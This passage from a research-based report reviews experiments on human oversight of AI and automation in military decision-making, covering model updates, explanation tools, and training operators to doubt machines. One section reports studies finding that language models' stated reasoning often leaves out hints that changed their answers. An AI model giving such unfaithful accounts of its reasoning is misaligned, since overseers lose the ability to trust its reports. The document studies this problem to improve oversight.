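This advantage lasts only as long as the errors stay where the reviewer expects them. In a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues tested this in the production-line game by replacing the assistant partway through with a more accurate one. When the new assistant made mistakes on objects that the old one had got right, the players' results got worse despite the higher accuracy, because they kept accepting advice on objects where they had learned to trust it. When the new assistant made mistakes only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, the update improved their results.

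The same thing can happen in the reviewer example. Suppose an update cuts the system's errors from 50 to 40. Only 10 are now in the group the reviewer distrusts, and the other 30 are among the 900 outputs the reviewer accepts without checking. In the distrusted group, 4 errors remain after review, and the reviewer makes 4.5 of the 90 right answers wrong. With the 30 unchecked errors, the total is 38.5, up from 29 before the update, even though the system itself makes ten fewer errors.

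Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring this risk by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the update broke at least 20 of the 950 answers that used to be right, so it would score no more than about 98 per cent. Even with a score that high, the update would make what the reviewer had learned useless.

The researchers also retrained models on data about criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Ordinary retraining did not preserve the old model's correct answers well. The researchers could preserve more of them by penalising new errors during training, but this sometimes lowered overall accuracy. A developer who wants the best test score has little reason to accept lower accuracy, but a military customer whose analysts have spent a year learning a tool's weak points might want the developer to accept it.

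### Evidence from language models

Later studies suggest that people find it especially hard to guess which questions a language model will get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants learned whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged whether a related one would be too. The researchers compared about 19,000 of these judgements, across 79 kinds of task, with how language models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had led people to trust them on other questions that they got wrong.

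Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* when they tested older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models were more accurate overall, but they still made mistakes on questions people considered easy. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or human checkers could spot them. The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. A new user's first rule would probably be to trust the model on easy questions, but that rule was not reliable for these models.

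Updates can change which tasks a model handles reliably within months. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. A user who had learned in March to trust GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 on such questions would have been misled by June.

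Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, and current systems may well handle primes and anagrams, but that does not make their remaining errors easier to predict. When errors are rarer, users have fewer chances to learn where they occur, and a reviewer who checks everything must be more accurate to improve the results.

An organisation can spare its analysts some of the work of learning how each new version of an AI system behaves. It could keep a set of past questions with known answers, including ones that earlier versions got wrong, and run them through the new version before analysts rely on it. This would reveal changes that analysts would otherwise discover by accident. It would be most useful for routine questions, which come up often enough to build a large set. Claims that a particular ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon are rare, so there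 may be few past cases with known answers on which to test the system.

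## Experiments on explanation tools

Learned systems lack written rules, so explanation tools are displays or text meant to show users why a system produced an output. For example, a tool might show an officer which part of an image led a classifier to label a truck as a missile launcher. If that part was a shadow beside the truck, the officer could reject the label before anyone fired.

### DARPA's programme

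The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, spent four years on this idea. Its Explainable AI programme began in May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the aim was for users to understand a system's strengths and weaknesses, predict its behaviour and know when to trust it, which amounts to having a good mental model of it.

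DARPA designed the programme for two kinds of user. One was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from an algorithm that raises many false alarms. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. The analyst would see an explanation with each recommendation. The operator would get one in an after-action review and use it to decide which tasks to delegate next time. For operators, then, DARPA mainly wanted to improve the mental model they brought to the next mission, and much less to help them diagnose a failure during the current one.

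DARPA recognised that an explanation could please users without helping them, so it measured several things separately. Users rated how clear and useful the explanations were. Researchers tested users' mental models by asking them to predict what the system would do, identify its strengths and weaknesses, and say how they would intervene. The researchers also measured how well users did the task and whether users trusted the system when they should. Each team was to compare its system with and without explanations, with partial explanations, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations.

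*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causes, so asking them whether they understand a system is not enough. It suggests having users draw a diagram of how the system works, which researchers can score against an expert's.

By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through online labour markets. Turek listed the main lessons in a set of DARPA slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. Users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

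That last lesson is the most encouraging one in the slides for people who supervise weapons, because the Patriot crews went wrong in unusual cases. But the slides give no effect sizes for it, and several experiments outside the programme found nearly the opposite.

### How a tool produces an explanation

One common way to find which regions of an image to highlight is to cover one patch at a time and rerun the classifier each time. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "fighter aircraft". If covering the tail lowers the score to 0.4 and covering the sky leaves it at 0.9, the tool colours the tail brightly and leaves the sky dark. The user learns that the tail affected the score, but not which feature of the tail mattered.

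A machine can sometimes use such highlights better than a person can. Turek describes "guided zoom", a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. Without anyone looking at the highlights, it corrected some of the classifier's first answers and raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

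A feature weighting shows how much each input contributed to an output. Gunning and Aha describe a method that treats the system as a black box and experiments on it from outside. Suppose a learned classifier gives a radar track a score of 0.90 for "missile". The tool makes hundreds of altered copies of the track, some slower, some flatter, some with a reply from an IFF transponder, and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The result might be

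score ≈ 0.20 + 0.40 × (no IFF reply) + 0.25 × (steep descent) + 0.05 × (high speed),

where each item in brackets is 1 if it is true of the track and 0 if not. The user sees a bar chart with a long bar for the missing reply and a shorter one for the descent. The formula is only an approximation, and it may be badly wrong for a track that differs much from this one.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that widely used tools of this type, such as LIME, blur the distinction between correlation and causation and can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. This is a fair warning about how people read the charts. A long bar for "no IFF reply" means only that the missing reply raised the classifier's score, but a hurried operator could easily take it as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

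Developers can train a second network to write rationales for the first network's labels by showing it many examples of people explaining a label in words. If the first network labels a video clip "two trucks loading", the second might add, "because the rear doors are open and people are carrying boxes." That sentence may describe the clip correctly even if the first network responded mainly to the warehouse in the background. Gunning and Aha note that this approach does not require anyone to identify what the first network's internal features mean, which is convenient but means the rationale may not describe those features.

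Language models can now explain their own answers, using the same process that produces the answers. An analyst can ask a chatbot why it flagged a cargo as nuclear-related and get a fluent paragraph within seconds.

### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Researchers call a model's stated reason for an answer faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. They can test this without tracing the model's inner workings by asking the model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, it was part of the cause, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

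In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this test to models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In an earlier study, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and to justify it with reasons unrelated to the pattern.

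Both studies used multiple-choice questions and hints that researchers had planted, and developers have since replaced the models. The rates may be quite different for a current system summarising intelligence. But the experiments show that a model can give a detailed and sensible account of its reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer, and that a reader who sees only that account cannot tell that anything is missing.

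How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on how the reader uses it. If a chatbot states that a manifest lists centrifuge parts on a particular page, the analyst can check that page, whatever led the chatbot to make the claim. An unfaithful rationale does more damage to someone who is trying to learn how the system behaves, because it gives them a false mental model. An analyst who believes that a chatbot judges cargoes by their part numbers will trust it on manifests with clear part numbers, even if it has been responding to the name of the shipping company.

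### People who understood the system and missed more errors

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that researchers often publish explanation methods without testing them on people. When they do test them, better understanding does not always lead to better oversight.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. All had limited familiarity with such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, such as that a language model generates the suggestions from the text already on the page. Everyone then had 15 minutes to write, with five more on request. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every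 five suggestions.

People who watched the longer video scored better on questions about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use. But their finished letters contained more errors for their length, a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word written. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much.

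The study is small and its result may not hold up. In a pilot with eight people, those who had learned how the system worked accepted faulty suggestions half as often as the others (11 per cent against 22), an effect in the opposite direction to that in the main experiment. Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained which suggestions people accepted, but it could still have affected the number of errors in the letters. The longer video also contained nothing that would help anyone spot a misspelling. The experiment does show that a general understanding of how a system works need not make people better at catching its mistakes, even simple ones that participants in both groups said they had noticed.

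Explanations also take time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. Compared with no explanation, the second decision took 1.9 times as long when the tool highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text description. Some of the extra time may have been useful thought, and people with a deadline would presumably read faster or skip the text.

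People in the same experiment spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first. This is sensible most of the time, but it means they gave explanations the least attention when they and the AI might both be wrong. Shared mistakes are the most dangerous kind for a crew because nobody is left to disagree.

### The Army's experiments with agents

The most favourable military evidence is older and comes from the Army Research Laboratory, where Jessie Chen and her colleagues studied how much information a software agent should show the person supervising it. In their three-level scheme, the first level shows the agent's goals and proposed actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are.

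Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme in a simulation in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants chose better as transparency increased, and neither their response times nor their workload rose.

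In this experiment, an explanation helped people reject bad advice at the time of the decision, without slowing them down. But the agent's designers knew its reasoning and could display it accurately, whereas an explanation tool for an opaque learned system has to infer or approximate the system's reasons. The participants also had outside information that the agent had not used, so they could easily see the error when its reasoning left out an order they had just read. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such information, and even an accurate account of Patriot's criteria would not have supplied it.

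### StarCraft players and a planted weakness

A DARPA team studied opacity more directly. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) built an explanation tool for software that had learned to play part of the strategy game StarCraft II. A human player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to the AI. The researchers deliberately gave the AI weaknesses, so that it played badly in about a third of the enemy's attacks. In one version, it stopped fighting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd.

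After playing, participants replayed earlier games with a tool that showed which factors had led to each of the AI's actions and what it would have done if those factors had been different. Their mental models and scores improved. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. Besides learning when to switch the AI off, some players moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI kept working.

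This is good evidence that explanations can teach people where a learned system fails, but weaker evidence that they help people diagnose a new failure. The AI's weakness was a short rule that the researchers had planted, and players learned it between games because the team had ruled out explanations during play as too complex. An experimenter guided the players, who read the explanations aloud. In effect, the tool helped them learn the AI's error boundary faster than they could have from practice and feedback. The participants were gamers with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft, not soldiers.

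Even with all this help, wrong mental models were hard to correct. Some players saw a few bad failures, decided that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying for instance that it was "scared of the big enemies". One player got the impression that the AI was a teammate with a plan when it was only attacking the nearest enemy. These players interpreted strange behaviour in terms of how people act, much as Perrow's operators had interpreted strange readings as signs of faults they already knew.

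The team had a similar experience with an AI it had earlier trained to play Amidar, an old arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The AI seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment, so the researchers expected their tool to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy." But the explanations made no sense, and the team spent a long time looking for a fault in the tool. When the researchers removed the enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the AI's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule about enemies.

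The failed explanations eventually led experts to discover that the system was brittle. They had first doubted the explanation tool, but they could alter the game and rerun it as often as they liked. A crew that saw a nonsensical explanation during an attack could not run such tests and would have to decide at once whether the classifier or the explanation was at fault.

### A clear model whose mistakes were harder to catch

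Researchers can avoid doubts about the explanation by using a model simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The version they saw had either two features or eight. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

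In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so by DARPA's measures they had the best mental model of it. But they were no better at following its advice on ordinary apartments, where people would on average have done best to accept the model's price.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone would pay for. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices nearer to the national average, gave the same result.

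The researchers suggested that the numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the odd layout. Alternatively, the procedure might have misled them, because they had to guess the model's prediction just before giving their own price. People with the clear model guessed accurately, so they had a number in mind that was far too high. The others expected the model to allow for the missing bedrooms and guessed lower.

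The fourth experiment dropped the guess to separate these possibilities. People with the clear model still corrected the mistake less, which supports the distraction explanation. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved everyone's estimates, and the clear model no longer did significant harm when people saw it. The harm was also absent from the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model.

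Both remedies are simple but would be hard for a crew to apply. The warning in the experiment was always right because the researchers had chosen the odd apartments. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but that model would miss some and flag some ordinary ones by mistake. Making one's own judgement first takes time and requires information besides the machine's output. A homebuyer can get that information from the floor plan, but an operator in a Patriot control station sees the sky mostly through the system being judged.

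The participants were lay people without a deadline, and their task had little in common with air defence. The study is still one of the most relevant here because its unusual apartments appeared without warning after a series of ordinary ones, much as the Tornado did.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations did not clearly protect even trained clinicians from the errors of a biased AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who judged from case descriptions and chest X-rays whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw an AI's predictions alone, and the others also saw images highlighting the regions that had influenced it. Without the AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A normal AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. An AI that the researchers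 had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

In the experiment that found a loss of 9.1 points, the explanations failed to expose the error, but clinicians who saw them did no worse than those who saw the biased predictions alone. The result therefore does not support the claim of persuasion in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a presentation on using AI to review nuclear safety, which cites the loss and concludes that the explanations "persuaded rather than exposed the error". AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) offers clearer evidence of persuasion. It describes a study in which people matched academic papers to suitable reviewers, and those who saw highlighted text from popular explanation methods were more confident and made worse decisions.

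In this research, the clinicians are the closest comparison to trained military operators. They knew far more about X-rays than the online participants knew about apartments, and the biased AI made a kind of mistake that was new to them. A crew would probably find the same task harder, because the clinicians were not under fire and did not have to answer within seconds.

### The cost of checking

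Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered an account that makes sense of many of these mixed results. They argued that people who accept a wrong answer from an AI may be weighing the effort of checking it against what they stand to gain, and are not necessarily biased or careless. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking the answer sufficiently easier than working it out unaided.

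Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten and accepting a wrong answer means losing 100 units, so that accepting without checking loses 10 units on average. If checking always catches the error, a person who wants to minimize losses will check whenever they can do so for less than 10 units.

| Task | Cost of working it out unaided | Cost of checking with the explanation | Choice without an explanation | Choice with one |
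|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | Work it out | Check |
| Hard, with a simple explanation | 30 | 4 | Accept | Check |
| Hard, with a difficult explanation | 30 | 25 | Accept | Accept |

The explanation prevents mistakes only in the second row. In the first row, people would have caught the error without it, and in the third, reading it is too much work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, and they helped more when they were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for right ones, and they valued explanations more when the explanations were simple or the mazes were hard.

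A maze suits explanations unusually well because finding a route can take minutes, but checking whether a proposed route crosses a wall takes seconds. Many earlier experiments used tasks without that difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of guessing the calories in a photographed meal. An AI can explain its answer by listing its estimate for each ingredient, but checking the list takes about as much work as making a new estimate.

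The account fits the Army's experiment, where participants could compare the agent's reasoning with an order they already had. It also fits the clinicians, because a bright patch on an X-ray shows where the AI found its evidence, but a doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia.

This account fits the apartment study less well. If the formula didn't make checking easier, people who saw it should have done about as well as those who didn't, but they did worse. Evidently, an explanation can distract people from the case itself as well as fail to save them effort. The StarCraft study doesn't fit neatly either, because the players got their explanations after the games, too late to help them check anything. They benefited by learning what to expect next time.

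Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by making them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that this reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct advice and were no more accurate overall. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a reason not to judge explanation tools by DARPA's finding that users prefer them.

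### A crew with seconds to decide

An explanation tool would have given the crew that fired at the Tornado little more information than they could have got by querying Patriot's computer. It would have made the classification easier to understand, but the crew would still have had to check it by asking someone else whether the track was a friendly aircraft.

Unlike the maze-solvers, a crew can put itself in danger by taking time to check, because if the missile is real, it gets closer while they read. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher stakes made people check more, but in the maze the only mistake that mattered was a wrong answer. For a battery under attack, a slow answer can do as much harm as a wrong one, so higher stakes may push a crew to fire sooner.

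*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) recommends limiting explanations to two or three seconds when users are under time pressure and saving longer versions for quieter periods. A crew can read "no IFF reply, descending" in three seconds, but that may not be long enough to question it, particularly if they have already reached the same conclusion and so have little reason to read on.

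On the *Gettysburg*, a tool that explained why the computer had labelled the F/A-18s "unknown" might have made things worse. It would have pointed to the missing IFF and Link 16 data, which the watch would probably have taken as further proof that the contacts were not friendly. A display showing that the ship was also failing to process replies from other friendly aircraft would have helped far more. The watch could have checked it quickly against any aircraft whose identity they already knew. Such a display reports the equipment's condition rather than explaining an output, so engineers can build one without working out how a learned system reaches its outputs.

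No experiment described here tested soldiers who had seconds to diagnose a fault they had never seen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but it varied who gave the advice and how confident the adviser was, so it is more relevant to training than to explanations.

Explanation tools are more promising for people with more time, such as the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Checking a chatbot's claims through links to its source documents is much faster than researching a cargo again. But an analyst still has to open the documents, and a manager who wants reports faster leaves less time to do so.

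## Experiments on training people to doubt a machine

Training might make people more careful with a machine's output even when no display can explain it. Experiments on such training measure up to three easily confused results: whether trainees trust the machine less, which researchers usually find out by asking them; whether they check its output against other evidence more often; and whether they correctly diagnose a failure they have never met before. Crews need the ability to diagnose, and neither lower trust nor more checking guarantees it. An operator can distrust a machine without knowing what is wrong with it, or look at every relevant reading without understanding what the readings mean.

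### The West Point experiment

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* in May 2025. Their participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, who will become Army officers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

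Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. Then they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten more pictures, with some features partly or fully hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

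The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

The main measure was how often people changed their answer. The paper's text gives 6.5 per cent for the cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent. On either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

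The researchers also counted how often people switched to a wrong answer from the AI, since changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. They counted only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 per cent of those rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

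The cadets appeared to be no better at accepting good advice. The researchers classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of a correct recommendation from the AI. These figures are hard to interpret because they may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its totals (516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public) are close to the number of easier rounds in which people would have received any AI advice, about 524 and 1,560. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice. The count of people who followed wrong advice doesn't have this problem, since nobody can switch to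 an answer they have already given.

The researchers think West Point's military training and teaching about AI probably helped, but they say their experiment cannot prove it. They did not assign anyone to a course, fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and those who did were tested three years after the public, when AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in five practice pictures, while the public managed 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who can recognise an aircraft need less advice about it. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The result may therefore owe as much to the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft as to any scepticism about AI, so it does not show which of the two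 an army should teach.

Lower trust does not seem to explain this. On a questionnaire about AI, the cadets scored slightly higher for trust than the public (0.61 against 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), although they were less inclined to think AI is more accurate than people. The experiment did not measure checking or require anyone to work out why the adviser was wrong. It also could not test what people do when a system fails to alert them to something, which is closer to what happened on the *Gettysburg*.

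The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled as extensively tested as for one labelled as still being tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, and giving more weight to a well-tested system is usually sensible. But in the experiment the tested adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. Officers in the field often can't check such a label either, and Patriot's crews never learned the results of its tests.

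### A little knowledge of AI

The public's results came from a larger survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about what the person had heard about AI and which AI tools they had used.

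Reliance on the AI rose with background and then fell. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Few people were at the top of the range, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

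These percentages include changes for the better, so the peak is not necessarily where people made the most mistakes. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with a stronger background in AI used the advice better. About half of the changes made by those with little background were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

The curve suggests that a short course in AI literacy could take beginners only as far as the point where they rely on AI most. This may have happened to the people who watched a longer video about their writing assistant and then missed more of its errors. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through a course. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they approach any puzzle.

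The West Point cadets scored well above the public on a similar index, which should put them past the peak. But when the researchers analysed the two groups together, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve, but it does not support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

### Trainees who saw the machine fail

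Instructors can also let trainees see a system fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each shown for ten seconds.

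On the first day the students learned to diagnose faults by hand. On the second they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

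Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the system more when all seemed well, making about 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 among those who had only received the warning. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18 per cent of the first group failed to notice in time, compared with 80 per cent of the second. By the thirteenth fault the gap had almost closed, because the second group had learned much the same lesson from one real failure. For an air-defence crew, the first real failure might endanger a friendly aircraft, so there is a strong case for having crews experience it in a simulator.

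The training did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed a wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, the students learned to doubt the function they had seen fail but kept relying on the other.

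The same laboratory measured trust, checking and errors separately in a larger experiment with the same kind of simulator. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to diagnose seven faults by hand, and admitted only those who passed a test. They then told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It later gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones.

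Trust fell sharply after an early failure. Among students who then saw 20 correct diagnoses, it recovered slowly but never matched the trust of students who had not yet seen the aid fail. Students' checking changed much less. Over the longer session, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, and the others looked at 92 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. This is the best evidence here that exposure to a failure prevents later mistakes, but it rests on 11 errors, and the second failure was of the same kind as the first.

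Five of those 11 students had looked at every reading that could have exposed the mistake. When the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four showed little or no awareness of what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An instructor who counted clicks would have judged these students' checking to be complete.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." Manzey also co-authored the experiments in which exposure to failures reduced some errors, so "prevented" probably means "eliminated". The evidence supports the review on that reading, since all the students in both experiments had been told to cross-check and many still followed a wrong diagnosis.

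### Whether a habit of checking carries over

Hawley's team had argued that rehearsing the 2003 shootdowns would prepare Patriot crews mainly for those shootdowns. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had also pointed out earlier that when a person has to take over from an automatic system, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average just then. Training on past failures provides neither if the current failure is not among them.

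Seeing a machine fail in training may teach people the habit of comparing its output with other evidence before they act, which could expose a failure nobody has foreseen. The experiment on missed alarms is evidence against this, because students who had met missed alarms in training were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. But with only 23 students in the two groups, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest carry-over from one kind of failure to the other.

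Teaching the habit directly may work better than leaving trainees to pick it up from examples. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested this in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008) with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, using an earlier version of the spacecraft simulator. All had about four hours of training and practised five faults. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 trainees learned six general rules, such as "Beware confusing one fault state with another!", while the others heard about how the European space programme recruits astronauts. A week later, everyone had to diagnose three faults they had practised and three they had not.

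Trainees who had learned the rules got 44 per cent of the new faults wrong, compared with 58 per cent in the other group. On practised faults, the figures were 30 and 48 per cent. The rules therefore helped with new faults, though no more than with practised ones.

It isn't clear that a habit of checking produced this improvement. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules encouraged more thorough checks, but the trainees who knew the rules spent less time with the graphs open, did not look at the flow readings significantly more often, and scored no better on a test of how the system worked. They may have interpreted the same readings more carefully. The researchers cite another experiment in which teaching operators in depth how the system worked improved both their mental models and their handling of new faults, so that approach also has some support.

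The trainees who used the rules also felt more tired, with an average fatigue rating of 54 out of 100 against 37, and kept the spacecraft's air within safe limits less reliably when a fault was new. The rules were less general than they sound, because the researchers had derived them partly from mistakes people made in earlier studies with the same simulator. The researchers also displayed the rules during the test on cards, posters and a large wall projection.

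The table sets out what each study found on the separate measures.

| Study | Trust | Checking | Following wrong advice | Diagnosing a new kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Slightly higher in cadets | Not measured | Less often in cadets | Not tested |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Higher with more background in AI | Not measured | Main results combine right and wrong advice | Not tested |
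| Bahner and colleagues | Not measured | More between alarms; no change for diagnoses | No difference | No better at spotting a wrong diagnosis |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Lower after a failure | Slightly more | Less often after a failure | Not tested |
| Sauer and colleagues | Not measured | No clear increase | No aid gave advice | Fewer wrong diagnoses |

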